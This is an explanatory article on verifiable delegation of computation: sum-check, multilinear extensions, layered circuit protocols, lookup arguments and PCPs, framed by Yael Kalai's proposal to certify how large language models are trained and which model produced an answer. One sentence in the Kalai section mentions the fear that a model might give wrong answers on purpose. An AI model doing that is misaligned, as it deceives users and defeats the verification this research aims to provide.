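# Verifiable delegation of computation and its use for certifying large language models and their outputs

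## The delegation problem and the proposal to apply it to language models

Verifiable delegation of computation is a field of cryptography and theoretical computer science that studies how a party with little computing power can check that a stronger, untrusted party ran a long computation correctly. The stronger party returns the result with a short proof, and checking the proof takes far less work than running the computation again. Blockchain platforms such as Ethereum use such proofs to validate transactions, according to a profile by the computing society ACM (2023) of the cryptographer Yael Kalai, who received its 2022 Prize in Computing for her work on delegation. In a later interview with the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023), Kalai suggested that a company offering a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could also use a proof to show that the model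 is the result of training on the data the company names.

Michael Walfish and Andrew Blumberg's 2015 survey *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* gives the example of a graduate student with a large genome analysis, who can rent a hundred computers for 12 hours for less than $200. The student does not own a hundred computers, so cannot repeat the analysis, and has no particular reason to trust the result. Disks corrupt data, technicians misconfigure software, and the firm that rents out the machines may have little incentive to look for errors. A dishonest firm could skip most of the work and send back plausible numbers.

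The student could send the same job to two firms and compare the results, but this helps only if the firms don't fail in the same way, and cloud providers tend to run similar hardware and software. Recomputing a small random sample of the results will catch a server that errs often, but probably not one that makes a single important error. Special hardware can provide evidence of which program it ran, but the student then has to trust the hardware. A proof of correctness would require few assumptions about what might go wrong, because a wrong result would fail the check whatever its cause.

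### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

The server sends back a result *y* and claims that *y* = *p*(*x*), where *p* is the program and *x* is its input. The server is called the prover because it argues for this claim, and the client is called the verifier because it checks the argument. "Proof" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics textbooks, because the verifier makes random choices while checking and a small chance of error remains.

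Such a system needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover follows the protocol. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim, except with very small probability, whatever a cheating prover does. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, states its main theorem with a soundness error of 1/2, so a cheating prover might succeed up to half the time. The verifier can reduce this error by repeating the protocol with fresh random choices, because the error probabilities multiply. After 40 repetitions, the cheating prover's chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

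A verifier could have both properties by running *p* itself, so delegation also requires speed. Goldwasser and colleagues ask for a verifier whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the input, but only with a power of the logarithm of the size of the computation. For a computation of a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 40. The honest prover should not have to do unreasonably more work than the computation itself requires.

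It is not obvious that short proofs exist. Kalai's example in ACM ByteCast is a chess position in which Black can force a win. The only direct proof is to list Black's replies to every possible sequence of moves by White, and that list grows exponentially with the number of moves. Cryptography makes short proofs possible, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. False proofs may exist, but finding one would be as hard as solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve, such as factoring very large numbers.

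A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Such a proof convinces the verifier that the prover has a witness, the secret values that make the statement true, without revealing those values. This property may well decide whether a company that regards its model and data as trade secrets takes part. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the notion in the 1980s, and according to Kalai any proof can be converted into a zero-knowledge one with fairly little overhead.

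### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

To know which computation a claim is about, the verifier needs at least the program, the output, and either the input or a digest of the input, a short fingerprint that stands in for it. For a language model, the input is a body of text that may run to trillions of words, so a digest is the only realistic option.

Hash functions produce such digests. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Changing one comma in a book gives an unrecognisably different hash. Publishing *H*(*d*) is therefore a commitment to *d*, because the publisher cannot later pass off other data as the original. If the data must also stay secret, the owner hashes them together with a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could guess the data, hash the guess and compare.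 *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a model made of decision trees, pairs its proofs with commitments to bind the prover to one value and keep that value hidden.

A single hash of a whole dataset has a drawback. To show that one record was in the dataset, the owner would have to hand over everything. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. Take four records, A, B, C and D. The owner first hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs:

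- *h*_A = *H*(A), *h*_B = *H*(B), *h*_C = *H*(C), *h*_D = *H*(D)
- *h*_AB = *H*(*h*_A, *h*_B) and *h*_CD = *H*(*h*_C, *h*_D)
- root = *H*(*h*_AB, *h*_CD)

The owner publishes only the root. To prove later that C is in the dataset, the owner sends C with *h*_D and *h*_AB. The verifier hashes C to get *h*_C, combines it with *h*_D to get *h*_CD, combines that with *h*_AB, and checks that the result equals the published root. A forged record would pass only if the owner had found two inputs with the same hash. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so it needs two hashes for four records, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion.

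*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) commits to a training set with a Merkle tree. Each leaf covers a training example, its label, and a note of its source, licence and preprocessing. The root fixes all of this, but it doesn't show that the notes are true or that the data is meaningful, since a Merkle tree over random noise is also valid.

### What a language model is

A language model is a function that takes a text, split into a sequence of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's weights, a list of numbers written as θ, determine what the function does. Large models have many billions of weights. Published families such as Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder differ in their details, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for language models, treats them as variants of a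 single design, the decoder-only transformer, with one training objective.

Training starts from weights that are mostly random. In each training step the program takes a batch of text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. It then adds up the negative logarithms:

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

This sum, the loss, is small if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. A token with probability 1/2 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 1/1000 adds about 6.9. (In practice the program leaves some tokens out of the sum by masking them.) The program computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A component called the optimiser sets the size of each move, usually using a running record of earlier changes.

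Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function *f* with

(θᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the state of the optimiser and *d*ᵢ the batch of data. A training run applies *f* again and again, often hundreds of thousands of times. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, known as checkpoints, and the last one is the finished model. Later stages of training may replace the loss with some other objective, such as a reward for good answers, but they too consist of steps that turn old weights and new data into new weights. For a verifier, then, training is a long program with a definite input and output, and the theory of delegation covers programs in general.

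Answering a question is a separate computation, which engineers call inference. The program feeds the question's tokens to the model, picks the next token according to the probabilities the model outputs, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The weights do not change during inference. A company may train a model once and then run inference on it billions of times.

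Outsiders can see more of this for some models than for others. Liu and Sharma distinguish fully open models, whose developers publish the data, training procedure and weights, from open-weight models, which come without the training data, and from models that customers can only query over the internet. Even a fully open model is hard to check, because the reader would have to repeat an expensive training run. Customers who can only send queries are worse off. They depend on a handful of companies and, as Ngo and Kim (2026) observe in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, have no guarantee that the model was trained appropriately. They also cannot tell which model produced a given answer, a problem that Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) address in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

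### From a herd of supercomputers to the cloud

The idea of checking a computation without repeating it predates cloud computing. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) imagined a Solver, which competes on the open market, and a Checker, a tiny and very reliable device. They wrote that their method would let one dependable PC monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software. Part of their motivation was the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which ran to about 15,000 pages and which they doubted any one person had been able to check in full. They thought a huge computation was even harder to check, because repeating it could also repeat a systematic error in the program. Their Checker instead reads a few randomly chosen places in a specially encoded record of the computation.

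Verifiable delegation remained theoretical for a long time. Research on interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover over several rounds, assumed a prover with such vast resources that theorists named it Merlin, as Kalai recalls in *Verifying Correctness* in Communications of the ACM. The encoded records were also impractical because, according to Walfish and Blumberg, generating and checking one would have taken thousands of years.

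In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed a protocol in which both prover and verifier are efficient, for computations that split well into parallel parts. The "muggles" in their subtitle are provers with only ordinary computing power. One of their examples was SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A malicious volunteer could report that a stretch of recording contained nothing, and the organisers could check only by searching it again. In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2009), Gennaro, Gentry and Parno described a scheme in which a weak client gives a function to "workers", who return each result with a proof in a single message. The client must first do a one-time preparation that takes about as long as computing the function once, so the scheme saves work only over many inputs.

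By then, renting computers had become common, and people had a practical need for a solution. Research groups began to build working systems, and Walfish and Blumberg report that trillion-fold speed-ups over naive implementations of the theory were not uncommon.

### Kalai's proposal and the questions it leaves open

In an ACM ByteCast interview released on 14 December 2023, the host, Bruke Kifle, asked Kalai how her research related to generative AI. She replied that people want to be able to trust the answers of language models, but it is unclear on several levels what that means. She asked whether the company made the model in the way it says, whether the data were good, and what it would mean to trust the model even if both were true. Each question becomes pressing only once the one before it has a satisfactory answer, so her order is a sensible one for examining the whole proposal.

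Kalai considered someone who does not trust the company that supplies a language model, such as OpenAI. Before turning to the model's outputs, she explained how the company could certify the model itself. The model is enormous, but the program used to make it is small. Kalai called this program a "neural net", by which she presumably meant the code that specifies the model's structure and training rule. The company could use her technology to attach a short proof that the model is the output of this program on a huge dataset. In the notation above, *p* is the training program, *x* the dataset and *y* the weights.

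The certificate she first started to describe would concern a different computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) separates verifiable training, which certifies the origin of the weights, from verifiable inference, which certifies that a specified model produced a particular output. Anyone who wants to trust an answer, and not just a file of weights, will need some link between the two.

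Kalai asked what it means for training data to be good, and how anyone would know that they are, even if the company has proved its claim about training. She offered a seemingly much easier case, in which somebody presents a string of bits and says that they are random. A fair coin produces 010001 and 000000 with the same probability, 1/64, so nobody can tell from the string alone whether it is random. Training data raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a dataset alone does not show whether somebody drew it from the right source in the right way. Kalai said that she and her colleagues were working on how to define good data.

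Kalai then supposed that the company was honest, the data good and the training run correct. Even so, she said, nobody understands what the training has generated, so how can anyone know that the model does what it should? Readers can check some answers, such as a fact the model says it took from Wikipedia. But if someone asks for the best thing to do against global warming, there may be no agreed right answer to compare with. Kalai also mentioned the fear that a model might give wrong answers on purpose. Cryptographers can prove a statement only after somebody has written it down precisely, and she had no precise version of "this model is trustworthy" to offer. When Kifle asked what research might come of these questions, she told him to ask again in a year.

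In August 2025, Kalai told Woods (2025), in *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*, that the resemblance between AI and cloud computing is partly superficial. She said that a cloud client knows which computation it wants, while the user of an AI model doesn't know how the model should arrive at its answer, or even what the input is: "I just want an answer." In delegation notation, this user has a *y* but no *p* to check it against. Kalai has since returned to interactive proofs as a tool for AI safety in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), written with Liyan Chen and Zoe Xi.

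## How a short proof of a long computation works

Training and running a language model consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix product is a simple example of a result that is easier to check than to compute. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that needs only one random vector. Modern proof systems apply the same idea, comparison at a random point, to polynomials.

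### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a server returns an *n* × *n* matrix *C* and claims that *C* = *AB*. The textbook way of computing *AB* takes *n*³ multiplications. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives 2.371552 as the lowest known exponent for matrix multiplication, but the algorithms that come close to it are too complicated for practical use.

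In Freivalds's check, the client picks a random vector *r* of *n* numbers and computes *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*. If *C* = *AB*, the last two results are equal. Each of the three steps multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the whole check takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 4,096, computing the product *AB* takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking it takes about 50 million.

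The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The integers modulo 97 are an example. After each operation the computer keeps only the remainder on division by 97, so 100 becomes 3, and −1 is the same number as 96. Division works because 97 is prime. To divide by 2, the computer multiplies by 49, since 2 × 49 = 98, which becomes 1. Nothing is rounded, and no number grows beyond 96. Real systems often use fields with 2¹²⁸ elements or more, but 97 is large enough for examples.

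Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A server returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50, and the client picks *r* = (3, 10). Modulo 97, *Br* = (75, 4) and *A*(*Br*) = (83, 47), but *Cr* = (83, 57). The second entries differ, so the client rejects *C*.

The error of 1 in the last entry showed up multiplied by 10, the second entry of *r*. The check would have missed it only if that entry had been 0, which happens with probability 1/97. In general, if a row of *C* contains a wrong entry, exactly one value in the matching position of *r* makes the errors in that row cancel, whatever the other entries of *r* are. In a field with *p* elements, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

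This holds only if the client picks *r* after receiving *C*. A server that knew *r* beforehand could easily build a wrong matrix with the right *Cr*. All the protocols below likewise require the prover to commit before the verifier makes its random choice.

Freivalds's check works only for matrix products, and the client needs the whole of *C*, which has almost 17 million entries when *n* is 4,096. A training run produces an enormous number of such intermediate matrices, so a proof that included them all would not be short.

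### Why polynomials expose errors

A nonzero polynomial in one variable of degree *d*, such as 5 + 2*X* + 7*X*² with degree 2, has at most *d* roots, in finite fields as well as for ordinary numbers. The difference between two different polynomials of degree at most *d* is itself a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d*, so the two agree at no more than *d* points. At a random point of a field with *p* elements, they agree with probability at most *d*/*p*.

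Two offices can use this to check whether their copies of a file are identical. Each treats the million characters of its copy as the coefficients of a polynomial. One office picks a random point *r*, evaluates its polynomial there, and sends *r* and the result to the other office, which evaluates its own polynomial at *r* and compares the results. If the copies differ in even one character, the polynomials are different and agree at fewer than a million points. In a field with about 2⁶¹ elements, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in a trillion, and the offices have exchanged only two numbers.

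This technique, called polynomial identity testing, checks whether two expressions define the same polynomial by evaluating both at a random point. It also works with several variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so *x*²*y* + *y* has total degree 3. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most *d* agree at a random point with probability at most *d*/*p*, however many variables they have.

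Two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point, so if a prover substitutes a wrong one, a verifier who checks a single random point will very probably detect it.

### Sum-check, round by round

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol in 1990. It proves the value of a sum

β = Σ *g*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₘ)

in which *g* is a polynomial in *m* variables and each *b* runs over 0 and 1. The sum has 2ᵐ terms, more than a trillion for *m* = 40. The verifier wants to evaluate *g* only once.

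The verifier can't reliably catch a wrong β by checking a random half of the sum in each round. In such a protocol, the prover sends two half-sums, one with *b*₁ = 0 and one with *b*₁ = 1. The verifier checks that they add up to β, picks one at random and continues with that half. If β is wrong, at least one half-sum is wrong too, but the verifier picks a wrong one with probability only 1/2 if the other is correct. Kalai (2025, *Lecture 20*) points out that this loss recurs in every round. With 40 variables, a prover who always hides the error in one half is caught with probability only 2⁻⁴⁰.

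Sum-check asks for a polynomial instead of two numbers:

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, sums over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial *g*₁(*X*) in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁ has the permitted degree and that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = β.
3. The verifier picks a random field element *t*₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that *g*₁(*t*₁) equals the sum of *g*(*t*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₘ), which has half as many terms.
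4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end the verifier evaluates *g*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₘ) and compares it with the last value the prover's polynomials imply.

Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy* modulo 97. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 3, 2 and 9, so the sum is 14. The prover claims 14 and sends

*g*₁(*X*) = *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 8*X* + 3.

The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 3 + 11 = 14 and picks the challenge 5. Since *g*₁(5) = 43, the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 43, and sends

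*g*₂(*Y*) = *g*(5, *Y*) = 10 + 23*Y*.

The verifier checks that 10 + 33 = 43 and picks the challenge 7. At 7, the prover's polynomial gives 10 + 161 = 171, which is 74 modulo 97. The verifier then evaluates *g* directly, for the only time, and gets *g*(5, 7) = 10 + 21 + 140 = 171, which is also 74 modulo 97. The verifier accepts because the two values match.

Now suppose the prover claims 15. The honest message 8*X* + 3 would fail, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 9*X* + 3, which passes because 3 + 12 = 15. But two different polynomials of degree 1 agree in at most one place, and these two agree only at *X* = 0. If the verifier's challenge is 0, the prover's claim becomes true, and the prover can pass the remaining checks with honest messages. With any other challenge, the prover still has a false claim to defend. For example,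 if the challenge is 5, the prover must defend the value 48 when the true value is 43.

The prover can try again in the second round by sending 10 + 28*Y*. This passes the check, since 10 + 38 = 48, but it agrees with the true polynomial 10 + 23*Y* only at *Y* = 0. At the challenge *Y* = 7, the prover's polynomial equals 206, which is 12 modulo 97, but *g*(5, 7) is 74, so the verifier rejects.

A cleverer prover can choose a different point for the two polynomials to agree, but must choose it before seeing the challenge. In *Sumcheck*, notes on Kalai's course, Tang describes the prover as looking for a chance to switch from wrong polynomials to correct ones. The probability of such a chance is at most 1/97 in each of the two rounds, so the prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent.

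With *m* variables and degree at most *d* in each, the bound is *dm*/*p*. For *m* = 40, *d* = 3 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, it is less than 2⁻¹²¹. The bound holds however much computing power the prover has, because it depends only on the chance of a lucky challenge, not on any problem being hard to solve.

Each message in that example consists of four field elements of 16 bytes, so the prover sends about 2.5 kilobytes to prove a sum of a trillion terms. The prover's computation is much larger because it has to add up the terms, but it need not be much larger than that addition. The number of terms halves in every round, and Thaler notes in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that in many applications the prover's work grows only linearly with the number of terms in the sum. He also notes that the SNARKs, or single-message proofs, with the fastest known provers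 are based on sum-check.

The verifier sends nothing but random numbers, which is why a hash function can later take over this role and remove the interaction. The verifier also needs no knowledge of *g* before the last step, apart from a limit on its degree. The protocols below make heavy use of this, because they apply sum-check to polynomials that the verifier could not write down. (The checks need exact arithmetic, although there is also an approximate version of sum-check.)

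### Turning a table into a polynomial

Weights, activations and training examples come as lists of numbers, and sum-check needs a polynomial. The multilinear extension connects the two. Take a list of 2ᵐ numbers and label each position with *m* binary digits, so that the list becomes a function *f* on strings of zeros and ones. There is exactly one polynomial that agrees with *f* on all these strings and has degree at most 1 in each variable. For a list of four numbers it is

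*f̃*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(0,0)(1−*x*)(1−*y*) + *f*(0,1)(1−*x*)*y* + *f*(1,0)*x*(1−*y*) + *f*(1,1)*xy*.

At each of the four corners, three of the terms are zero and the fourth equals the matching list entry. For the list 0, 3, 2, 9, the formula simplifies to 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*, the polynomial from the last example. The run of sum-check in that example therefore proved that the four numbers in the list add up to 14.

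The extension is also defined at points such as (5, 7) that don't correspond to any position in the list, and its values there depend on all the entries. If two lists of a billion numbers differ in one entry, their extensions are different polynomials in 30 variables with total degree at most 30, so they agree at a random point with probability at most 30/*p*. For polynomials in one variable with a billion coefficients, the bound would be nearly a billion divided by *p*.

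The computer evaluates the extension at a point by fixing one variable at a time, which halves the list at each step. For *x* = 5, it combines the entries for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 with weights 1 − 5 = −4 and 5. The list 0, 3, 2, 9 becomes −4·0 + 5·2 = 10 and −4·3 + 5·9 = 33. For *y* = 7, the weights are −6 and 7, and the result is −60 + 231 = 171, as before. The total work is proportional to the length of the list.

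### A matrix product as a sum

Each entry of *C* = *AB* is already a sum, *C*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *A*(*i*, *k*)*B*(*k*, *j*). Write the row and column numbers in binary, and let *Ã*, *B̃* and *C̃* be the multilinear extensions of the three matrices. Then

*C̃*(*x*, *y*) = Σ_b *Ã*(*x*, *b*) · *B̃*(*b*, *y*)

where *b* runs over the binary strings that number the columns of *A*. Both sides have degree at most 1 in every variable of *x* and *y*, and they agree whenever *x* and *y* are binary, because there the equation is just the definition of the matrix product. Since the extension is unique, the two sides are the same polynomial.

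For the matrices in the first example, *Ã*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k* and *B̃*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y*. Suppose the verifier asks for *C̃* at the random point (2, 3). The prover answers 100, or 3 modulo 97, and supports the answer with the polynomial (5 + *K*)(8 + 2*K*), whose values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100. The verifier picks the challenge 4 and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 9 × 16. It then computes *Ã*(2, 4) = 9 and *B̃*(4, 3) = 16 from the matrices and accepts because the products match.

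For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the sum runs over strings of 12 digits, so there are 12 rounds. The methods compare as follows:

| | Verifier's multiplications | Numbers the prover sends | Prover's work beyond computing *AB* | Chance that a false claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing *AB* | about 69 billion | none | none | none |
| Freivalds's check | about 50 million | about 17 million (all of *C*) | none | at most 1/*p* |
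| Sum-check at one point of *C̃* | about 34 million | 37 | proportional to *n*² | at most 24/*p* |

The prover may compute *AB* with any algorithm, and proving the result adds little work compared with the multiplication. Most of the verifier's work is evaluating *Ã* and *B̃* at one point each, which requires reading both matrices.

Often the verifier does not have both matrices. In a neural network, *A* may be the output of the previous layer, which only the prover has computed. The verifier can then ask the prover for the value of *Ã* at the required point and for a proof that the value is correct. If *A* is itself a matrix product, another sum-check can provide this proof. Repeating this step reduces a claim about the final result to one about an intermediate matrix, then an earlier one, and eventually the input. The prover never sends the intermediate matrices.

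### From the output of a circuit back to its input

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this chain to computations in general. They describe a computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two field elements. Such a circuit can also express logical operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not *x*" is 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" is *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" is *x* + *y* − *xy*. A circuit's size *S* is its number of gates, and its depth *D* is its number of layers, each of which takes its inputs from the one before. Depth measures how long the computation would take if all the gates in a layer worked at the same time.

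A verifier could trace an error through the circuit gate by gate. If the output is wrong, at least one of the two values that went into the last gate must also be wrong, so the verifier could ask for both, pick one at random and continue towards the input. Kalai calls the soundness of this scheme "pathetic" because, in the worst case, the verifier has to guess correctly in each of the D layers and catches the prover with probability only 2⁻ᴰ.

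The 2008 protocol instead makes one claim about a whole layer at a time. The output layer has number 0 and the input layer has number *D*. The values of the gates in layer *i* form a list, and *Ṽ*ᵢ is its multilinear extension. In a form that later authors simplified slightly, the protocol uses the equation

*Ṽ*ᵢ(*z*) = Σ [ addᵢ(*z*, *b*, *c*) · (*Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁(*b*) + *Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁(*c*)) + multᵢ(*z*, *b*, *c*) · *Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁(*b*) · *Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁(*c*) ]

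where the sum runs over all pairs of gates *b* and *c* in layer *i* + 1. The functions addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. If *z* is the label of a gate, addᵢ(*z*, *b*, *c*) is 1 when that gate adds the values of *b* and *c*, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. For a real gate *z*, all terms but one vanish and the equation gives the gate's value. At other points the protocol uses the multilinear extensions of the wiring functions.

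The verifier starts with the claimed output and evaluates its extension at a random point. Each layer then takes three steps:

1. The prover and the verifier run sum-check on the equation. The last check requires *Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁ at two random points, *b*\* and *c*\*.
2. The verifier cannot compute these two values, so the prover supplies them, and the verifier uses them to complete the check.
3. The prover and the verifier merge the two new claims into one, and move on to the next layer.

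Without the third step, the number of claims would double with every layer. To merge two claims into one, the verifier draws a line through *b*\* and *c*\*, and the prover sends the polynomial that describes *Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁ along this line. Suppose *Ṽ*ᵢ₊₁ is again 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*, and the points are (5, 7) and (6, 9). The line is (5 + *t*, 7 + 2*t*), and the polynomial along it is 171 + 76*t* + 8*t*². At *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 it gives 171 and 255, the two values the prover has already supplied. The verifier then picks a random *t*, and the prover has only the value at that point left to prove. If either of the supplied values was false, the polynomial is also false and will very probably be wrong at the random *t*.

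After *D* layers the only claim left is about the input. The verifier knows the input and evaluates its extension directly.

#### What depth costs

Kalai calls an interactive proof doubly efficient if the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the time *T* that the computation takes, and the verifier's is much less than *T*. The older proofs, with Merlin as the prover, met only the second condition. In a protocol by Adi Shamir, the prover's running time is exponential in the product of the memory the computation uses and the logarithm of *T*. For a computation of a million steps that uses 100 bits of memory, this is about 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

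In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover's running time is polynomial in *S*, and the communication is proportional to *D* times a power of log *S*. The verifier's running time is the input length times a polynomial in *D* and log *S*, which later analyses reduced to roughly the input length plus *D* log *S*. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first implementation. They reduced the prover's work to the order of *S* log *S*, and others have since made it proportional to *S*.

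For a circuit with a thousand layers of about a billion gates each, or a trillion gates in total, sum-check and merging need roughly 210 field elements per layer, so the whole proof is about 3.4 megabytes. The proof is so much smaller than the computation because the circuit is shallow. If each gate depends on the output of the one before it, the depth *D* equals the size *S*, and the verifier saves nothing.

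The work within a training step splits well into parallel parts, but each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the circuit's depth grows with the number of steps. If a run has 100,000 steps and each step is a circuit like the one above, the full circuit has 100 million layers and the proof is about 340 gigabytes. Even at that length, the chance of error is below 2⁻⁹⁴ in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements. Designers can avoid this depth by having the prover commit to intermediate results, such as the weights after each step, and then prove the steps in parallel.

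The verifier also has to evaluate the wiring functions at random points. For an irregular circuit, this can take as long as reading the circuit's full description, which is as much work as running the computation. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require the circuit to be log-space uniform, meaning that a program with very little memory can generate its description. The verifier can then delegate the evaluation of the wiring functions too, and the prover proves those values with the same kind of protocol. For other circuits, the verifier can evaluate the functions before knowing the input, but it can use the results for only one proof. The wiring functions of neural networks are easy to evaluate because the networks repeat a few operations in a regular pattern.

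In the final step, the verifier evaluates the extension of the input. This requires reading the whole input, which takes a long time if it is a training set of trillions of words and is impossible if it includes secret weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier's running time no longer depends on the input's length if someone reliably supplies the value of the extension at the required point. Cryptographic commitments can provide that value, but this assumes that the prover cannot break them.

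### Lookup arguments for functions that are not polynomials

Language models also use operations that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. The function ReLU, common in neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Other parts of a model need exponentials, square roots or rounding. In a finite field, "positive" has no natural meaning, since −1 and 96 are the same number modulo 97. Every function on a finite field equals some polynomial, but the polynomial's degree can be almost as large as the field, which makes a bound such as *d*/*p* useless.

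One solution is to split numbers into bits. For a 16-bit input, the prover supplies 16 extra values, proves that each is 0 or 1 by showing that *b*² = *b*, and proves that together they make up the input. The sign is then one of the bits. But a million uses of ReLU require 16 million extra values.

A lookup argument replaces the calculation of a function with a table of every permitted input and its correct output. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 pairs. The prover shows that each input-output pair in the computation appears in the table, and the verifier does not need to know where.

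A small example is the table for ReLU on the integers from −2 to 2, which contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair (*x*, *y*) into the number *x* + 10*y*. Modulo 97, the table becomes 95, 96, 0, 11, 22. Suppose the computation used the pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, 0), which become 96, 22, 96. The prover also states that 96 occurs twice, 22 once, and the other table entries never.

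One widely used method then compares two sums of fractions:

Σᵢ 1/(*X* − *a*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ/(*X* − *t*ⱼ)

The left side contains the numbers *a*ᵢ from the computation, and the right side contains the table entries *t*ⱼ with their counts *m*ⱼ. In the example, both sides are 2/(*X* − 96) + 1/(*X* − 22). If the prover had used the false pair (−1, 1), which becomes 9, the left side would contain the fraction 1/(*X* − 9). No choice of counts can produce this fraction on the right, because 9 is not in the table. The two sides would therefore be different functions, as long as there are fewer than *p* lookups.

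The verifier tests the equation at a random *X*, which the prover learns only after committing to the pairs and the counts. Multiplying out the denominators gives an equation between polynomials whose degree is less than the number of lookups plus the number of table entries, so the usual bound applies. For a million lookups in a table of 65,536 entries, a false pair passes with probability about a million divided by *p*. To prove the two sums, the prover can add the fractions pairwise in a circuit that keeps numerators and denominators separate. A million fractions take about 20 rounds of addition, so the circuit is shallow and suits the layered protocol.

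Tables become impractical when inputs are long. A table for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion entries, so designers split the input into shorter pieces. This is easy for the exponential function because *e*ᵘ⁺ᵛ = *e*ᵘ · *e*ᵛ. The prover looks up the upper and lower 16 bits in separate tables of 65,536 entries each and multiplies the results.

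## Succinct arguments and the assumptions they rest on

A run of sum-check convinces the verifier who picks the challenges, but a record of the run doesn't necessarily convince anyone else. In the example with the false total of 15, the prover would have gone undetected if the challenge had been 0. A prover and a cooperating verifier could agree on 0 beforehand and publish a transcript in which every check passes, and a reader couldn't tell whether the challenges were random. Kalai told Communications of the ACM that to prove something to the world in this way, "you'd need to interact with each and every person". A company with millions of customers instead needs a certificate, a single message that anyone can check at any time.

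### Proofs and arguments

Interactive proofs also cover only some computations. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, explains that they cannot help a fast verifier check a computation that needs about as much memory as time. Researchers get around this limit by weakening soundness.

In a proof in the strict sense, a false claim fails even if the prover has unlimited computing power. An argument is sound only against provers with realistic resources, a weaker property called computational soundness. Cryptographers establish it by showing that anyone who could cheat could also solve a problem they believe is hard. The MIT lecture slides *The Evolution of Proofs in Computer Science and the Existence of SNARGs* explain why cryptographers accept this weaker property. Full soundness would imply that every computation of *T* steps has an ordinary written proof that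 a reader could check in far fewer than *T* steps, and few theorists believe that.

### Kilian's construction

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a long string that encodes an ordinary proof, such as the full record of a computation. The encoding spreads every error so widely that a verifier can detect it by looking at a few random places. The PCP theorem states that any proof of length *T* can be encoded this way in a string of length polynomial in *T*. The verifier reads three bits, catches a false claim with some constant probability, and repeats the test to become more certain.

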